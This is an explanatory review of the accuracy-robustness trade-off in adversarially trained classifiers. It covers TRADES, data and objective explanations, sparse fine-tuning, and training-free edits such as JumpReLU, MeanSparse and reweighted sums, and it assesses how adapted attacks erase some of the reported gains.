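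These numbers come from the benchmark's tables, which some of its figure captions contradict. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% standard accuracy, but their mean is 87.5%. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested under the l-infinity budget, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest drop in standard accuracy from the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points.

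The matched baselines are less reliable than the table suggests. For 94 of the 184 matched models, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so *VanillaBench* uses the accuracy of a related architecture. For instance, it gives WideResNet-70-16 the CIFAR-10 baseline of WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.3%. That is lower than the 96.0% listed for WideResNet-28-10, although the 70-16 network is deeper and wider than either. The largest networks therefore probably lose more accuracy than the benchmark reports.

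On CIFAR-100, the error seems to overstate the loss instead. The most robust model, a WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, has 75.1% standard accuracy and a reported loss of 20.2 points. That implies a baseline of 95.3%, which looks like the CIFAR-10 figure used by mistake. The loss would be only 5.6 points against the 80.75% that WideResNet-28-10 reaches on CIFAR-100. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches is therefore safer to use than 17.5, though it covers only ten models.

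All the ImageNet matches are exact, but the baselines use the networks' original training recipes rather than later, better ones. About a quarter of the robust models in the two l-infinity CIFAR groups used additional training data. Both choices make the loss in standard accuracy look smaller.

Comparisons within one laboratory avoid most of these problems. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 to 95.3% accuracy with ordinary training and 85.5% with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. That loss of about ten points roughly tripled the network's mistakes on unaltered images. Accuracy also falls after a short run of adversarial training. The network that Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs ended about eight points below the *VanillaBench* baseline for its architecture.

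### Features that an attacker can reverse

The best-known argument that some loss is inevitable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They describe an artificial task with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. With 100 weak features, the task looks like this:

- The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y the other 5%.
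- Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1.

A single weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time. But the average of all 100 has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for standard accuracy will rely on the weak features, because together they predict the label much better than the strong feature does.

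Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6. Moving each weak feature by 0.6 against the label changes its mean from 0.3y to −0.3y, so the average is right only 0.13% of the time. The same attack can move a strong feature of 1 only as far as 0.4, which does not change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. In this task, making the classifier robust lowers its standard accuracy by almost five points.

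A more sophisticated classifier cannot avoid the trade-off. On some inputs, the strong feature points to one label and the weak features to the other. Without an attack, this happens when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. Under attack, it happens when the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, because the attacked weak features have exactly the same distribution as unaltered ones from the other class. Each point of standard accuracy gained by relying on the weak features therefore lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data would not help, since the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distributions.

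Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, whereas adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they supplied only the more informative pixels. As they added weaker pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. Deep networks trained on photographs are much harder to inspect, so the evidence that they lose accuracy for the same reason is less direct.

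### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

Zhang and colleagues turned the trade-off into a setting that the trainer can adjust. They start from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is 100% minus standard accuracy, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. One network had 84.9% standard accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Its robust error under that attack was therefore 43.4%, made up of 15.1% natural error and 28.3% boundary error.

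Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the training objective:

minimise over f the average, over all (x, y), of [ L(f(x), y) + β · the maximum over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x. The second measures how far the classifier's output on x′, an attacked copy of x, differs from its output on x. The second term does not involve the correct label, so it can also use unlabelled images. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training. If β is very large, the easiest solution is to give every image the same label, which makes the outputs consistent but the classifier useless.

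The figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD.

| β | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

The first points of robust accuracy each reduce standard accuracy much less than later ones do. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds six points of robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by 5.3. The loss also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

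TRADES can start from pretrained weights, so someone fine-tuning an existing classifier can choose β based on how often they expect attacks. A photo organiser that nobody has much reason to attack might need only a small β, if any.

### Are the classes too close together?

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an extreme case in which inputs lie on a line and the label switches every ε, the farthest an attacker can move an input. The attacker can therefore move any input to a point with the other label, so a perfectly accurate classifier can be fooled on every input. The most robust classifier predicts the same label for every input and is right half the time.

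In real photographs, images from different classes are usually too far apart for an attacker to make them identical, according to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports the l-infinity distance between images, which is the largest difference between matching pixel values. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can make two images identical by altering both only if they start within 16/255, or about 0.063, of each other. Classes in the other datasets tested were also separated, except for a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

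They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and an attack can move an image by at most r. The classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from any other. An attack can change each distance by at most r, so the right class is still at least as near as any other. They conclude from this proof and their measurements that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". The theorem does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' example because the classes in that example overlap.

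The proof is sound, but measuring a finite set of images cannot establish that the underlying classes are separated. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test, although no classifier for that task can be both robust and 99% accurate. In that task, two points from opposite classes count as too close if no feature differs by more than 1.2. Even when the strong features agree, the chance that all 100 weak features are that close is about 1 in 10²⁵, so tens of thousands of sample points would almost certainly look well separated.

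The theorem also assumes that the classifier knows where every possible image of each class lies. With only a training set, the closest substitute is to compare an input's pixels with those of known images, which is well known to work poorly for photographs. Yang and colleagues accept that the remaining problem is how to train a network that achieves what the theorem shows is possible.

Both sides also appeal to human vision. People recognise objects accurately and do not notice such small changes, which suggests a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile patterns that people ignore. A network that gave up those patterns might become as robust as a person but lose its advantage in accuracy.

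### Would more data remove the loss?

One of Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks correctly labelled 99.8% of its unaltered training images and about 93% of them under attack. On test images, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network had enough capacity to fit both unaltered and attacked images, but it generalized poorly to new ones. Very small networks may lack that capacity. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that "we just struggle to learn robust classifiers that generalize well".

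One remedy is dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES with β = 3 raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES raised standard accuracy by less than a point, leaving it more than seven points below an ordinary network's.

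Limited data can cause a loss of standard accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this with linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. In a version of their example, the true rule multiplies an input's three coordinates by the weights (1, 0, 0) and adds the results. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 0. Many sets of weights fit this input, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 0), which is wrong only in the first weight.

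Adding a second training input, (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1 changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right before, is now wrong. If the second coordinate of future inputs has more than three times the variance of the first, the average squared error rises, so the additional example makes the learner worse even though its label is correct. A third example that fully determined the weights would eliminate the error.

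Adversarial examples could have a similar effect on a network. They are correctly labelled images close to the training images, and the network may fit them in a way that makes it less accurate elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in standard accuracy shrank with more labelled training images, and they suggested that it would disappear with infinite data.

Tsipras and colleagues had reported a different trend. In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, and began to reduce it as the training set grew. Both findings could be right if the loss in accuracy first grows with the amount of data and later shrinks. But CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so neither set of results shows what would happen with far more.

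Unlabelled images are easier to collect. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels them, and a second network trains adversarially on both these and the original images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that this improved standard and robust accuracy over adversarial training at every labelled training set size they tried, with the largest gains at the smallest sizes. In a toy problem, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that self-training removed most of the loss in standard accuracy. The CIFAR-10 comparison shows that unlabelled data can reduce this loss, but not that it can eliminate it.

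Trainers can also use an image generator to produce more labelled images. A generator trained only on the original training set adds no new observations, but it may fill gaps between the existing images. *VanillaBench* cites adversarial training with diffusion models, a type of image generator, among the attempts to ease the trade-off. The average standard accuracy of newly published robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.6% in 2020 to 93.2% in 2023. Generated data may explain part of the rise, but architectures and training methods changed too. The best ordinary model was still six points ahead.

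### Is the training objective at fault?

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, blame the objective of adversarial training rather than a shortage of data or capacity. When they attacked a robust network, its logits changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They infer that training has already made the network too insensitive to changes in the difficult images, which keeps the decision boundary from moving to a better place.

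Another explanation is that the difficult images started near the decision boundary, where a small change in the logits can change the label. In that case, the measurement would not show that the classifier had learned them too well.

Their remedy adds a penalty that encourages the logits to change at a constant rate along the path from an image to its attacked copy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised standard accuracy from 82.9% to 83.2% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 48.0%.

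*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, looked at fragile training images, whose predicted class an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly affected the network's robustness, but weakening them on the other images reduced it considerably. The full method, which combines weaker attacks on the fragile images with another consistency penalty, reached 83.7% standard accuracy and 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 93% standard accuracy, so the better objective recovered less than a tenth of what was lost.

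Nobody has yet shown that the loss of standard accuracy on photographs is inevitable, or found a way to avoid it. Even if unlimited data would remove the loss, someone patching a classifier may be unable to avoid it, because they usually have a fixed set of training images and limited computing time.

### Changing all the weights or only a few

The loss in standard accuracy depends on which features the patched classifier relies on, so a patch that changes fewer weights does not necessarily lose less. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, a linear classifier that averages the 100 weak features and gives the strong one a weight of zero has 99.87% standard accuracy and 0.13% robust accuracy. Raising that single weight to 5 makes the strong feature decide practically every case, so standard accuracy falls to 95% and robust accuracy rises to 95%. Setting the 100 weak features' weights to zero as well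 would change every weight in the classifier but leave both accuracies at 95%.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) tests the idea on large image networks. Its method, SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients under attack, then fine-tunes only the top 5% of the weights in the network's main layers and freezes the rest. The paper compares SAFT with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a vision transformer called ViT-B.

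| Method | Weights trained | Standard accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | None | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.2 million | 85.0 | 41.2 |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.6 | 41.6 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.5 | 38.6 |

SAFT matched the robustness of full fine-tuning while updating 3.6% of the weights, but standard accuracy fell by 2.5 points more than with full fine-tuning. On two other transformers, its standard accuracy was nearly five points lower than full fine-tuning's, and its robust accuracy was two to three points lower. With most of its weights frozen, a network has less capacity to adjust to the attacks and still recognise unaltered images.

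Accuracy also depends on which weights are trained. Training a random 5% gave 52.3% standard accuracy and 11.9% under 20-step PGD, compared with 82.6% and 44.4% for SAFT's selection. Choosing the weights by their gradients on unaltered images gave 54.3% standard accuracy, little better than choosing at random.

Changing only a small set of weights still has practical advantages. The owner can distribute 3.1 million new values and their positions instead of all 85.2 million weights. SAFT also reduced peak memory during training from 6.6 to 5.6 gibibytes, but it saved almost no time because each step still computes the gradients for the whole network.

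The training objective affected standard accuracy more than the number of weights updated did. When Wang and colleagues replaced the usual adversarial loss with TRADES, SAFT's standard accuracy rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack fell by only 0.6 points. Full fine-tuning with TRADES had slightly lower standard accuracy, at 86.2%. An owner who wants to protect standard accuracy should therefore try adjusting the objective before restricting which weights can change.

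## Which changes inside the network harden it without retraining?

An owner can also keep the weights unchanged and edit the operations that use them. This requires no adversarial examples and at most one pass over the training images. So far it has done little for ordinary classifiers. Several edits appeared to add a few percentage points of robust accuracy to adversarially trained networks, but the best-documented gain vanished when testers adapted their attack to the edit. Gains are larger when the owner also fine-tunes the edited network on adversarial examples, but this requires much of the work the edit was meant to avoid.

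### Ignoring small signals

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A faint change to an image reaches the later layers as many small changes to these sums, so a natural defense is to make the units ignore small values.

Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, did this by raising ReLU's threshold from zero to a positive number κ:

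- J(z) = 0 if z ≤ κ
- J(z) = z if z > κ

With κ = 0.07, a sum of 0.05 becomes zero and a sum of 0.09 passes unchanged. The owner uses one κ for the whole network, chosen on held-out images according to how much standard accuracy they are willing to lose. Setting κ back to zero restores the original network.

The results below are for CIFAR-10, under a seven-step PGD attack with full access to the edited network. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the edit, in per cent.

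| Network | Original training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Ordinary | 89.5 → 87.5 | 6.4 → 18.6 |
| WideResNet | Ordinary | 94.3 → 92.6 | 0.4 → 1.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 92.1 → 91.1 | 0.7 → 0.9 |
| WideResNet | Adversarial | 93.7 → 93.0 | 60.4 → 67.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | Adversarial | 91.7 → 90.1 | 54.0 → 59.7 |

The edit barely helped the two modern networks with ordinary training. It seems to have added six or seven points to the adversarially trained ones, but the attack was probably too weak to confirm that. Even before the edit, the adversarially trained WideResNet had higher standard and robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' larger network, although Erichson and colleagues had trained it with one-step attacks, which take less computation, on only part of each batch. They also give the attack's ε as 0.01, but ε in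 their formula is the size of a single step, so the total budget is unclear.

The jump at κ can also hide useful directions from the attacker's gradient. Suppose a unit's sum is 0.06. Its output and slope are both zero, so the gradient doesn't reflect that raising the sum by 0.02 would lift the output from zero to 0.08. Under ReLU, the same increase would raise the output by only 0.02. The edit therefore blocks some small changes and magnifies others, and PGD has trouble finding the ones it magnifies.

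Other results in the paper fit this explanation. DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as locally linear, needed changes of 14.3% of the image's overall size to fool the ordinary WideResNet after the edit, up from 1.4% before. With a trust-region attack, which limits how far it relies on such an approximation, the figure rose only from 1.3% to 1.9%. Most of DeepFool's tenfold increase therefore reflects the attack's difficulties rather than the distance to the decision boundary. PGD also succeeded more often against the edited networks when given more steps. Erichson and colleagues count the additional computation as a benefit, since real attackers have limited resources, but PGD's greater success with more steps means that the seven-step figures overstate robust accuracy. They also compare their 67.9% favourably with the 65.7% reported for thermometer encoding, a defence that Athalye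 and colleagues had already broken.

### Pulling activations to their mean

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) moved the flat region from zero to the average activation in *MeanSparse*. They work channel by channel, a channel being the set of units that look for the same pattern at different places in an image. One pass over the training images gives each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The edited network then applies this rule to every value z in the channel:

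- M(z) = μ if z lies within ασ of μ
- M(z) = z otherwise

(The formula printed in the paper compares the output with the threshold, which must be an error for the input.) If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α is 0.25, the threshold is 0.1, so an activation of 0.27 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.35 passes unchanged. The reasoning is that small deviations from the mean carry little information about an image but give an attacker many places to add small changes. Raising α removes more of these deviations, but eventually it also removes information the classifier needs.

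Amini and colleagues applied the rule to the leading networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, while standard accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.63%. AutoAttack accuracy also rose from 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, where the 2024 leaderboard submission for MeanSparse uses a budget of 4/255. These are large gains for that leaderboard. The unedited CIFAR-10 network had needed 300 million synthetic training images to get 2.6 points ahead of the best network from 2023, and MeanSparse seemed to add another 1.6 points without changing any weights.

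All these networks had already been adversarially trained. When Amini and colleagues applied MeanSparse to ordinarily trained networks, it did not make them robust. The owner of an ordinary classifier would therefore have to harden it by other means first, and could then expect a point or two more from MeanSparse if the reported gains are real.

### The same network under an adapted attack

Like JumpReLU, MeanSparse has a region where the output is constant and the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that this could mask gradients, and added black-box tests and their own adaptive attack in the appendices. The maintainers of RobustBench then ran both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA, which gives the attacker a usable gradient through the flat region. All figures are robust accuracy percentages at 8/255.

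| Data | Network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, Auto-PGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

The RobustBench figures for CIFAR-100 show the same pattern as those for CIFAR-10, with the adapted attack removing the whole gain and leaving the edited network slightly below the original. The original networks may also be less robust than their scores suggest, but they contain no flat operator, and AutoAttack tends to be fairly accurate for networks without one. The first deficit, 0.61 points, is only 61 of the 10,000 test images, too few to mean much, but the second, 2.13 points, is harder to dismiss.

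MeanSparse is meant to remove small changes, but it magnifies changes at the edge of its flat region, which can plausibly make a network easier to attack. In the example above, raising an activation from 0.29 to 0.31 moves the output from 0.2 to 0.31, more than five times as far. An attacker with a usable gradient can look for activations near that edge. The ImageNet gain was measured using AutoAttack without BPDA, so it is suspect for the same reason.

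The leaderboard shows a similar reversal for a different kind of edit. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2021) added a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The underlying network had 66.56% robust accuracy, and the new version had 71.28% under AutoAttack. The new version's accuracy fell to 64.20% when testers also used images made by attacking the underlying network.

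That test is easy to run on any edited network, because the owner still has the original. Copied adversarial examples are often weak evidence when two networks have different weights, but an edited network shares most or all of its weights with the original. Erichson and colleagues also found that images that fooled a network with a low κ often fooled versions with a higher κ, while images made at a high κ transferred much less well to versions with a lower κ. An attacker who knows nothing about the edit can therefore often fool the edited network with images made against the original, which may be publicly available to download.

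### Disrupting a word-by-word search

Attackers of text classifiers replace or misspell words. Le and colleagues tried to patch these classifiers by making their scores hard to compare across queries. Of the 14 attacks they tested, 13 search step by step. The attacker changes a word, queries the classifier, notes how far the score for the correct label falls, and keeps the most damaging change before trying the next. This works because the same classifier answers every query.

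Their method, SHIELD, breaks that assumption. It freezes everything except the last layer and replaces that layer with five small prediction heads. The combined output is

ŷ = (1/5) · the sum over j of αⱼ · wⱼ · ỹⱼ

where ỹⱼ holds the scores from head j and wⱼ is a learned weight that depends on the sentence. The factor αⱼ is partly random. SHIELD adds noise to the weights, divides by a temperature τ and converts the results into shares that add up to one. When τ is low, one head gets nearly all the weight. Training also rewards the heads for relying on different words, so altering one word can hand the sentence to a head that reads it differently, and the attacker ends up comparing scores from different heads.

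The new heads need training, so the patch involves a little retraining as well as a change of operations. They increase the number of parameters in BERT, a widely used language model, by 8.3%. Le and colleagues tested the patch on film reviews, hate speech and clickbait. Averaged over three attacks and the three tasks, it raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 31% to 58%, compared with 45% for adversarial training. On unaltered text, BERT did about as well as before. Across all 14 attacks, three tasks and four kinds of network, accuracy under attack rose in 154 of 168 cases.

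The attacks are unusually varied, but none of the attackers had the weights or adapted to the heads. Le and colleagues also tuned τ on two of the three attacks used to compare SHIELD with adversarial training, which gave SHIELD an advantage.

SCPNA, the attack that does not search, rewrites whole sentences using fixed templates. Across the nine combinations of three networks and three tasks in the main results, the patch raised average accuracy under SCPNA from about 36% to 39%. Under TextFooler, which searches word by word, it raised average accuracy from about 21% to 50%. If the patch had removed most of the adversarial sentences, it might have helped more against SCPNA. The results fit a patch that mainly disrupts the search, though SCPNA is only one attack, and accuracy also rose only slightly under some of the attacks that search.

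An attacker can avoid the disruption by searching on another classifier, such as an unpatched copy, and submitting only the finished sentence. Le and colleagues say they designed SHIELD against direct attacks, not transferred ones. SHIELD may still be worth having where each query costs money or attracts attention, for example in a moderation service that limits how often one account can post.

### Replacing the sum with something like a median

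Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, edit the weighted sum itself. A unit with weights a₁ to a_D and inputs x₁ to x_D computes

z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_D x_D

This is D times the mean of the D products. The mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the products, so the unit can be described as solving a least-squares problem:

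minimise over z the sum over d of (z/D − a_d x_d)²

Squaring lets one extreme product pull the answer a long way. Statisticians often deal with outliers by using absolute distances instead, a method called least absolute deviation:

minimise over z the sum over d of |z/D − a_d x_d|

The solution is to replace the sum of D products with D times their median. Suppose the five products are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their sum is 1.5, and five times their median is also 1.5. If an attacker raises the last product to 5.5, the sum rises to 6.5, but five times the median is still 1.5.

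A network needs an operation that it can compute quickly and differentiate, so Hou and colleagues approximate the median by repeated reweighting. They start from the ordinary sum, z⁽⁰⁾ = z, and update it with

z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = D · (the sum over d of w_d a_d x_d) / (the sum over d of w_d), where w_d = 1 / |a_d x_d − z⁽ᵏ⁾/D|

Products far from the current average get small weights. In the example, the attacked unit's output starts at 6.5, and its products average 1.3. The product of 5.5 is 4.2 away from that average and gets a weight of 0.24, while the others get weights between 0.83 and 1.11. One update lowers the output to 2.83 and a second lowers it to 1.82, close to the unattacked value of 1.5. The code adds a small constant to each distance to prevent division by zero.

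Hou and colleagues also analyse how much one corrupted product can affect the result. Its effect on the ordinary sum grows in proportion to its distance from the average. After one round of reweighting, its weight shrinks about as fast as the distance grows, so the effect levels off.

The analysis is less encouraging for the l-infinity threat model, in which the attacker can change every input a little. If all five products rise by 0.1, none is an outlier, so the median also rises by 0.1 and the edited output moves by 0.5, as much as the sum does. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found larger benefits under limits on the number of changed pixels or on the l2 length of the change than under an l-infinity limit.

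### How much tuning does the median need?

Replacing every sum outright ruins a deep network, so Hou and colleagues mix the two operations:

output = λ · (ordinary sum) + (1 − λ) · (reweighted sum)

At λ = 1 the network is unchanged. The method can be tuned at three levels. At the lowest, the owner keeps all the weights and tries different values of a single λ shared by all layers. At the next, a short run of adversarial training (five epochs) finds a separate λ for each layer while the weights stay frozen. At the highest, the same run also adjusts the weights.

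The untuned edit looks impressive on handwritten digits. The figures are percentage accuracies for a three-layer network under the one-step fast gradient sign attack.

| Version | Unaltered | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.8 | 31.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Edited, λ = 0.6, no tuning | 88.1 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 12.4 |
| Edited, λ tuned | 81.5 | 75.3 | 61.2 | 20.1 |
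| Edited, λ and weights tuned | 86.1 | 81.7 | 75.8 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial training, no edit | 76.4 | 66.0 | 57.6 | 9.1 |

At a budget of 0.1, changing the sums raised accuracy under attack from 2.6% to 49.0% and lowered standard accuracy by less than three points. But the attack takes only one step, and a single step is least reliable when a unit's response to its inputs is strongly curved, as the reweighting makes it. The network also misreads one digit in eleven, whereas Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network reached 99.2% accuracy on the same kind of digits, so it seems risky to draw conclusions about good classifiers from this one.

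For CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues used a ResNet18 with an eighth of the usual width and a PGD attack.

| Version | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (λ = 1) | 67.89 | 41.46 | 16.99 | 3.17 |
| Edited, λ = 0.9, no tuning | 59.23 | 40.03 | 23.05 | 8.71 |
| Edited, λ = 0.8, no tuning | 40.79 | 28.32 | 20.27 | 13.70 |
| Edited, λ tuned | 69.08 | 44.09 | 24.94 | 12.63 |
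| Edited, λ and weights tuned | 71.79 | 50.89 | 39.58 | 30.03 |

Here even the mildest version of the untuned edit lowered accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 from 41.46% to 40.03%, and standard accuracy by almost nine points. It did help at 16/255. The apparent gains at 32/255 mean little, since a classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10%.

Hou and colleagues do not say how they trained the original network in this table, but it must have had adversarial training or something close to it. It starts at 41.46% robust accuracy, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 0.0% on RobustBench at 8/255. The row without tuning therefore shows what the edit does to an already hardened model, whereas the digits experiment showed robustness from ordinary weights.

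Hou and colleagues suggest that the edit works badly in deep networks because its errors accumulate across layers. The median approximates the mean well only when the products are spread fairly evenly around it. ReLU sets many of a layer's inputs to exactly zero, and if more than half of a unit's products are zero, their median is zero too. A unit that responds strongly to a few inputs would then lose its signal. Tuning can move λ towards 1 in the layers where this does the most damage. In the digits network, tuned under the strongest attacks, λ settled at 0.46, 0.03 and 0.13 in the three layers, so the first layer kept much more of its ordinary sum than the other two.

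When the weights were also tuned, accuracy at 8/255 rose by more than nine points. Some of that gain may come from the five additional epochs rather than the new operation, since the table doesn't include the original network fine-tuned for the same number of epochs. Hou and colleagues ran that comparison on LeNet, a small network for digits, and the edited version stayed ahead throughout ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the edit can improve on fine-tuning alone, at least in a small network.

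The paper's strongest result comes from a full-width ResNet-18, which reaches 80.4% standard accuracy and 52.6% accuracy under AutoAttack after weight tuning. Adversarial weight perturbation, the best of the eight comparison methods under AutoAttack, reaches 81.2% and 46.9%. The highest RobustBench entry for a ResNet-18 trained without additional images has similar robust accuracy (52.48%) but higher standard accuracy (85.71%).

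An adapted attack might lower the 52.6%. Under C&W, an older gradient-based attack, the edited network kept 64.1% accuracy, 11.5 points more than under AutoAttack. For the eight comparison methods, that difference was between one and eight points. A gap this wide can mean that the gradients point simpler attacks in the wrong direction. None of the attacks was built for the reweighted sum. A tester could start by holding the weights w_d fixed while computing the gradient, or by computing it through the ordinary sum instead, much as BPDA did with MeanSparse. AutoAttack also missed the weakness of MeanSparse, so the 52.6% is provisional.

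Hou and colleagues also report that the edit improved certified accuracy under randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the votes. Masked gradients cannot inflate this result, so it supports the view that the edit has a real effect. However, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, not to the edited network on its own.

The edit also slows the classifier down every time someone uses it, so Hou and colleagues' description of the untuned version as having zero cost is true only of training. An ordinary layer can sum its products as it goes, but the edited layer has to keep them separate to compare each one with the average. A layer with 784 inputs and 256 outputs has 200,704 products per image, and every round of reweighting goes through all of them. The extra computation is presumably why several of the experiments used narrow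 networks.

### Why ordinary networks gain so little

Measurements on LeNet suggest why small thresholds cannot make an ordinary network robust. Hou and colleagues attacked images of digits with a budget of 0.3 and recorded the largest change to any single value in each layer. In the unedited network, it was 1.56 after the first layer and 3.34 at the last. In the version with reweighted sums, it was 1.19 after the first layer and 0.57 at the last. These numbers are only a rough guide because the layers may use different scales, but they fit the idea that an ordinary network amplifies the attack as it passes through. By the later layers, the disturbance is too large to remove with a threshold that still lets the network recognise unaltered images. JumpReLU or MeanSparse could remove much of the disturbance only after adversarial training has taught the network to keep it small.

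The reweighted sum produced the largest reported gain at 8/255 for networks that start with no robustness. Hou and colleagues applied it to MLP-Mixer, an image network built from simple layers. With eight blocks, the original had 79.0% standard accuracy and 0.01% accuracy under PGD, and the edited version had 78.3% and 20.6%. They don't say whether they tuned the edited version's weights, and masked gradients cause PGD alone to overstate robustness more often than any other test. If the result survived an adapted attack, it would be the best evidence so far that an edit can make an ordinary network more robust.

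A more recent edit, *Curvature Tuning* (2025), changes the activation function without adding any jumps. It replaces ReLU's sharp corner at zero with a smooth bend, and one parameter, β, sets how gradual the bend is. At β = 1 the function is ReLU. The figures below are accuracies, in per cent, under l-infinity attack for ReLU and two smooth functions, Swish and SoftPlus.

| Data | ReLU | Swish | SoftPlus |
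|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.17 | 13.60 | 14.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.47 | 6.37 | 6.53 |

On ImageNet, Swish raised accuracy under attack from 0.00% to 4.50%. Under l2 attacks, the best setting for Swish on all three datasets was β = 1, which leaves the network unchanged, and SoftPlus added less than a point on the two CIFAR sets. Under l-infinity attacks, the best values of β were about 0.99, so the useful range is narrow. Smooth activation functions obscure the gradient less than functions with jumps do, which makes these small gains more believable than larger ones from flat functions. The attack still succeeded on about 85% of CIFAR-10 images, and it must have been weaker than AutoAttack at 8/255 if an ordinary network kept 11% accuracy under it.

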